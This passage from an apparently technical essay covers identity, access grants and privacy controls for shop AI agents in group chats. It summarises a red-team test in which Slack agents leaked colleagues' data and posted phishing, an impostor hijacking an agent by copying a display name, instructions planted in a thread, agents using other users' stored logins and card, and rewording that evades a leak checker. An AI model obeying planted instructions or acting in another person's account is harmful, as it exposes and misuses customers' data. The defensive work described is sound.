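operations:  view orders, report a missing parcel
expires:     2027-03-31
```

To let Ana act for him, Ben has to create a grant on his own account page, not in the chat, after a step-up login. Ana then logs in as herself, the ownership check finds the grant, and the log records her name. Ben can withdraw the grant without changing his password. If Ben can't manage his affairs at all, a staff member has to examine Ana's legal authority to act for him.

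A parent who opens a child's account can receive a similar grant that expires when the child is old enough to take over. For an older child, the grant might cover payments but not private messages.

A company administrator needs access to many accounts, and a switch would hide who made each change. The administrator should act under their own name, with rights that come from their role. An agent that works for them doesn't need all those rights. Under Snowflake's rule, the agent's permissions are

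P(agent) = P(user) ∩ P(scope),

so it can do only what both the user's role and the session's limit allow. An administrator who may change any account can thus give the agent read access alone. The limit needs testing, however. Blocking a powerful role in Snowflake does not remove permissions that the user's main role inherits from it, and some stored programs can change data during a session that is meant to be read-only.

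With a grant, the verified principal stays the same but the target account changes, so mistakes are still possible. An accountant with rights to forty clients could ask for "the latest invoice" and receive the wrong client's. As with support employees, the remedy is to limit each session to one client. For Ana, who occasionally checks on one parcel for Ben, showing the account owner's name before any change may be enough.

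| Situation | Better choice | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ana uses her own second account | Switch | A login for that account, or an earlier link between the two |
| Ben takes over the tablet | Switch | Ben's full login |
| Ana helps Ben with his orders | Access grant | Ana's login and Ben's recorded permission |
| An employee manages customer accounts | Role and a limited session | The employee's login, with step-up for sensitive changes |

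### When the owner cannot log in

If Ben loses his phone and forgets his password, he can't prove his identity in the usual way, and Ana can claim to be in the same situation. The agent should treat both as unverified. It can explain and start the recovery process, but it should not judge whose story is more convincing.

NIST recognises four general ways to recover an account: using a code the owner saved in advance, using a code sent to an address on file, using a code sent to a trusted person the owner named earlier, and repeating the original identity check. Recovering an account with two-factor login requires two codes obtained by different methods, one code plus a remaining login factor, or a repeated identity check. How long a code may remain valid depends on how the owner receives it.

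| Where the service sends the recovery code | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|
| Text message or telephone call | 10 minutes |
| Email | 24 hours |
| Postal address in the contiguous United States | 21 days |
| Postal address elsewhere | 30 days |

Repeating an identity check is less useful to a shop than to a bank. A bank that examined Ben's passport when he opened the account can examine it again. The shop never checked his passport, so seeing one now would show only that someone has the same name as the customer. NIST excludes this method for accounts opened without an identity check. The shop can best prepare by asking customers to add a second contact and save a recovery code while they can still log in.

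Every recovery should also trigger a notice to the contacts already on the account. NIST requires services to support at least two notification addresses, and the notice must explain what to do if the owner didn't start the recovery. The shop should make it easier to freeze an account than to enter it, because freezing an account by mistake does less harm than letting the wrong person recover it. NIST requires only one login factor to report a lost device, and lets services suspend a login method after checking a contact address.

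Notices help only if the owner has time to react. NIST mentions that recovery may involve long waits but sets no standard period, so each service has to decide how long a delay is justified. The numbers in this example are invented, and a shop should use its own. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 recovery requests a month without strong evidence, and ten come from attackers. With a three-day wait, the 990 honest customers lose a total of 2,970 days of access. If seven of the ten real owners see the notice in time, the shop prevents seven takeovers, and honest customers wait about 424 days in total for each one prevented. That might be too much for an account with old order histories but reasonable for one with stored payment cards.

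The wait doesn't protect the account if all the contacts are out of date. It is also hardest on people who have just changed their phone number, fled a shared home or lost everything in a theft. The shop can reduce the harm by helping them without opening the account. For example, a courier can search for a missing parcel without anyone showing the caller Ben's address.

Human review is the last resort when no code or contact works. Reviewers can consider evidence that the automated process does not accept, such as a death certificate or a court order. An impostor can deceive them, so they need written rules about acceptable evidence, and valuable accounts may need a second reviewer. A fluent conversation with the agent should not count as evidence. Review costs money, takes days and requires customers to hand over sensitive documents, which some don't have.

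After a successful recovery, the identity system should end every session on the account, because a thief may still be logged in. It can also delay new payment details and large refunds for a few days, which gives the real owner another chance to freeze the account if the wrong person has recovered it.

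## Agents shared by several people in one conversation

An account switch ends one person's session before another's begins. In a group thread, however, Ana may write one message and Ben the next while both remain in the conversation. The system therefore has to identify the customer separately for each message, and each reply has to be suitable for everyone who can read it.

### Several speakers in one text

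Developers train language models mainly on conversations with one user. Yang and colleagues, whose Muses-Bench tests measured how often models leak secrets to unauthorised speakers, note that the usual message format has one role each for the system, user and assistant. The interfaces they tested had no separate roles for several users. A developer who connects such a model to a group thread has to put everyone's messages in the user role and label each with the speaker's name, which the model processes as ordinary text.

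The merged text also breaks the rule that kept a one-person conversation safe, C ⊆ R(u), under which the context C holds only records that user u may read. If V is the set of people who can see the thread, the rule becomes

C ⊆ ⋂ R(u), taken over all u in V.

The context of a shared conversation must contain only data that everyone present is allowed to read. If Ben is in the thread and isn't allowed to see Ana's orders, a single lookup of them violates this rule, even if Ana asked for it and the tool checked her rights correctly.

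### A month of attacks on two Slack agents

At the DEF CON 34 conference in 2026, Beede presented *Confused Deputies in Slack*, which describes a month-long red-team test. To find weaknesses, testers attacked two agents that employees already used in Slack. One, Saturday, helped with IT and security, and the other, DevBot, helped software developers.

Three of the findings concern whose authority an agent uses. The agents acted through service accounts with more rights than the employee making the request. In threads with several people, the testers got an agent to leak other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. Access to GitHub, where developers store code, continued after a user explicitly disconnected it. The testers also obtained part of a service account's credentials and got an agent to post a phishing message in a channel for all staff.

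The public abstract doesn't name the models or explain how the GitHub access persisted. It also gives no rates, so the findings show that these failures occur in working systems but not how often.

The first two failures need different fixes. Running each tool call with the requester's own permissions would stop the service accounts from giving employees extra access. But it would not protect Ana's email once a lookup she was entitled to make had put it in a thread with Ben. As the GitHub finding shows, disconnecting a service must also revoke every credential the agent can still use for it.

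### Who sent this message?

A chat platform knows which account sent each message and can supply a permanent user ID separately from the text. The shop should use that ID and ignore the display name, which the sender can change. In *Agents of Chaos*, an impostor copied the owner's display name and took over an agent in a new channel. The paper suggests putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, but the model would still have to compare that ID with the sender's. OpenClaw, an open-source project for personal agents, disclosed a flaw that could give one Slack user the access intended for another. It advised operators to list permitted people by their stable Slack IDs until they installed the repaired version.

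A platform ID is not yet a shop account. Ana and Ben each have to link the two once by logging in on the shop's own page. An email address is not enough, as the ServiceNow flaw showed. The application can then attach a record to every message:

```
sender:   platform user 58213, linked to account 2002 (Ben)
thread:   flat-move
readers:  Ana, Ben
text:     "And where is mine?"
```

The dispatcher takes the verified principal from this record, exchanges Ben's login for a delegated token and runs the ownership check as usual. If the ID matches no account, or more than one, the agent can only answer general questions.

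Each message also needs its own model run. If Ana and Ben write at nearly the same time and the application sends both messages to the model together, nobody can tell whose request led to a tool call.

Thread membership should not replace access checks on each user. A specification by the open-source project CNOE (2026) lets administrators open agents, tools and document collections to a Slack channel, but each user must still pass their own access checks before using them.

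### Ana and Ben ask about their orders

Ana and Ben are moving into a flat together and have added the shop's agent to their group chat. Both have linked their accounts.

| Event | What the software does | What appears in the thread |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks where her order is | Looks it up with Ana's token and sends her the answer privately | A note that Ana has a private reply |
| Ben asks, "And where is mine?" | Looks up Ben's order with his token and sends him the answer privately | A note that Ben has a private reply |
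| Ana asks for a refund on order 7315, which is Ben's | Finds the owner, finds no access grant and refuses | A reply that her account has no such order |
| Ben writes that he is Ana, using Ben's phone, and wants to cancel her latest order | Treats the message as Ben's and asks him privately to confirm a cancellation on account 2002 | A note that the request needs confirmation |
| Ana replies "yes" in the thread | Ignores it as an approval, because the pending question belongs to Ben | Nothing |

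The model needs Ana's question to interpret Ben's "mine", but not the answer she received. The application therefore keeps one shared context for the thread and a private one for each person. When Ben makes a request, the model receives the shared context and his private one, and everything it writes from them goes only to Ben. Fixed code writes the public notes, because a model that had just read Ben's order might mention it in them.

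Ana can still influence Ben's requests through the thread. She could tell the agent to cancel Ben's order the next time he asks about a delivery. His question would then start a run that uses his token and has her instruction in its context. If the model obeyed her, the cancellation would pass the ownership check. Anthropic faces a similar problem with Claude Tag, its agent for shared workspaces such as Slack channels. Replies from people who aren't allowed to use the agent are marked, and the model can read them as context but does not act on them. Marking helps, but a model might overlook the mark, so the shop should also ask Ben privately to confirm before it changes anything on his account.

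### Memory with an owner and a list of readers

Agents may also keep notes after a thread ends. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose shared memory contained other users' passwords. They used AppWorld, a simulation with 99 users, and stored 763 logins together. In their main setup, a search returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps a task required. The agents rarely used these logins. An agent based on DeepSeek used them in none of 60 runs with one style of note and in three of 60 with another.

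A harsher test replaced the user's own login with someone else's and presented it as the user's record. Each of the seven agents then acted in the wrong account in 28 to 33 of its 35 runs. Checking only whether the task succeeded could miss this error. In one run, an agent bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed every official test.

Naming the login's owner in each note cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 runs, with the notes otherwise identical. An instruction to use only the requester's own logins did much less, and one model still used another person's login in 25 of 35 runs, down from 31. But when the notes wrongly named the current user as the owner, two models used the other person's login in 32 and 30 of 35 runs with one wording. An unverified claim of permission also led them to act in the named owner's account in 17 of 20 runs. The owner's name must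 therefore come from the authenticated session in which the agent writes the note. A shop's agent has no reason to store passwords.

An owner label helps the agent decide whose account a note concerns, but a group also needs a rule about who may read it. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, labels each item with the people present when the agent recorded it. Code outside the model admits an item m to the context only if

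V ⊆ A for at least one A in AuthSets(m),

where V is again the set of people who can see the conversation, and AuthSets(m) contains the original audience and any audiences added later by explicit permission. A note about the moving date from the group chat has the audience {Ana, Ben}, so the agent can use it there or in a private chat with either of them. A note about Ana's present for Ben has the audience {Ana} and stays out of the group. A summary of both notes gets only the readers they have in common, in this case Ana. If their friend Cara joins the chat, the agent can use neither note until someone permits it for all three.

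(Liu designed the rule for a personal agent, whose owner may see everything. A shop's agent would need no such exception.)

In 10,000 computer-generated histories, an ordinary search put at least one forbidden item in 82% of its contexts. None of the 200,000 contexts built under this rule contained one, by design, because code removes forbidden items before the model runs. More informatively, the top five results under the rule included 97.2% of the relevant permitted items on average, compared with 67.4% for the ordinary search, where similar facts about other people took up places. However, the rule depends on correct identification, so if the software mistakes Cara for Ben, it will give her Ben's notes.

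*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which three simpler methods each stopped one user's entries from reaching another: keeping a separate memory store for each user, filtering by owner, and checking ownership of the results. Separate stores are enough for most organizations, but they lose facts that a group legitimately shares.

### What Harness-MU enforces and what it asks of the model

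Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, built a system around the model to protect secrets in group conversations. It has four components:

| Component | Task | What controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | Records who may see which secret before any model runs | Code |
| Mediator | Plans whether to grant or politely refuse each person's request | A prompted model, which receives the permissions as fixed facts |
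| Workers | Write a separate reply for each person without the others' chat histories | Code separates the histories, but a prompt tells the model what to withhold |
| ComplianceChecker | Searches each reply for protected text and replaces the reply with a refusal if the reader lacks permission | Code |

Fan and colleagues tested it with four models on the 216 access-control scenarios from Muses-Bench. Conversations lasted up to ten rounds with DeepSeek and up to five with the other models. The table shows the benchmark's privacy and utility scores, with utility labelled "usefulness".

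| Model | Privacy, one ordinary agent | Privacy, Harness-MU before the final check | Privacy, complete Harness-MU | Usefulness, one ordinary agent | Usefulness, complete Harness-MU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6% | 93.2% | 100% | 59.7% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 71.5% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 93.9% | 100% | 69.7% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5% | 98.9% | 100% | 25.7% | 58.9% |

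The planning and the separate replies made the agent much more useful but barely changed privacy. Nearly all of the privacy gain came from the final check, which never blocked an authorised user. The system used about five times as many tokens with DeepSeek, but the replies arrived 11% sooner because the Workers run in parallel.

The perfect privacy scores are less impressive than they look because the final check and the test detect leaks in much the same way. The check searches a reply for listed words or numbers, ignoring capitalization, and the test counts leaks by the same kind of match, so a reply that passes the check will almost automatically count as safe. If the secret is a salary of $84,000, a reply that gives it as "eighty-four thousand" could pass, as could a translation or a rounded figure. If Ben asks whether Ana earns more than $80,000, the answer "yes" contains no protected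 text. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that disguised wording can evade the check and suggest tracking how information flows through the system.

The Workers for unauthorised users had probably received the secret, since they could hardly have leaked it otherwise. It would be safer to withhold it from them. Liu's rule would do this before the model ran, and text matching could then flag mistakes in the permissions. Harness-MU's tests also involved no tool calls, so they provide no evidence about changes to accounts.

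### When one person's request needs another's data or approval

Ben asks the agent in a group chat whether his parcel or Ana's will arrive first. His permissions cover his own orders but not hers. If the agent combined the permissions of everyone in the chat, Ben could read all of Ana's orders. If it used only the permissions they share, neither could look up even their own orders.

An access grant from Ana would solve this, but it might let Ben see all her orders when he needs only one date. The shop could instead ask Ana privately to approve a single disclosure, telling her exactly what it will share and with whom. Only Ana's linked account could approve it, and the approval would cover nothing else. However, Ana may not answer for hours, and frequent requests may lead her to approve without reading. Telling Ben that the agent is waiting for her permission would also reveal that she has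 a parcel, unless the agent gives the same reply when she has none.

Payments are harder still. If Ben asks to charge a sofa to Ana's card, Ana has to authorize the payment. The software could use her token after she approves the exact amount and seller, and record Ben as the requester.

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* argues that no one person's permissions are always right for a shared channel. The agent instead acts under its own accounts, with access that an administrator chooses for the channel. Anthropic says that everyone in the channel gets the same access, and that connections to personal accounts work only in direct messages. This is safe only if every member is entitled to everything the agent can reach there, as on a team whose members may all use the same code and documents. Tenable cites Anthropic's warning that access attached to a public channel extends to anyone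 who joins it. OpenClaw tells operators to assume that everyone who can message an agent shares its authority over tools, and to run separate agents for people who don't trust each other.

Customers are not such a team, so the shop should use each sender's own rights and ask the other person when a request needs more rights than the sender has. No study described here compares this arrangement with channel-wide access. The experiments by So and colleagues exclude authorised delegation, and Liu's rule covers what an agent may read but not what it may do.
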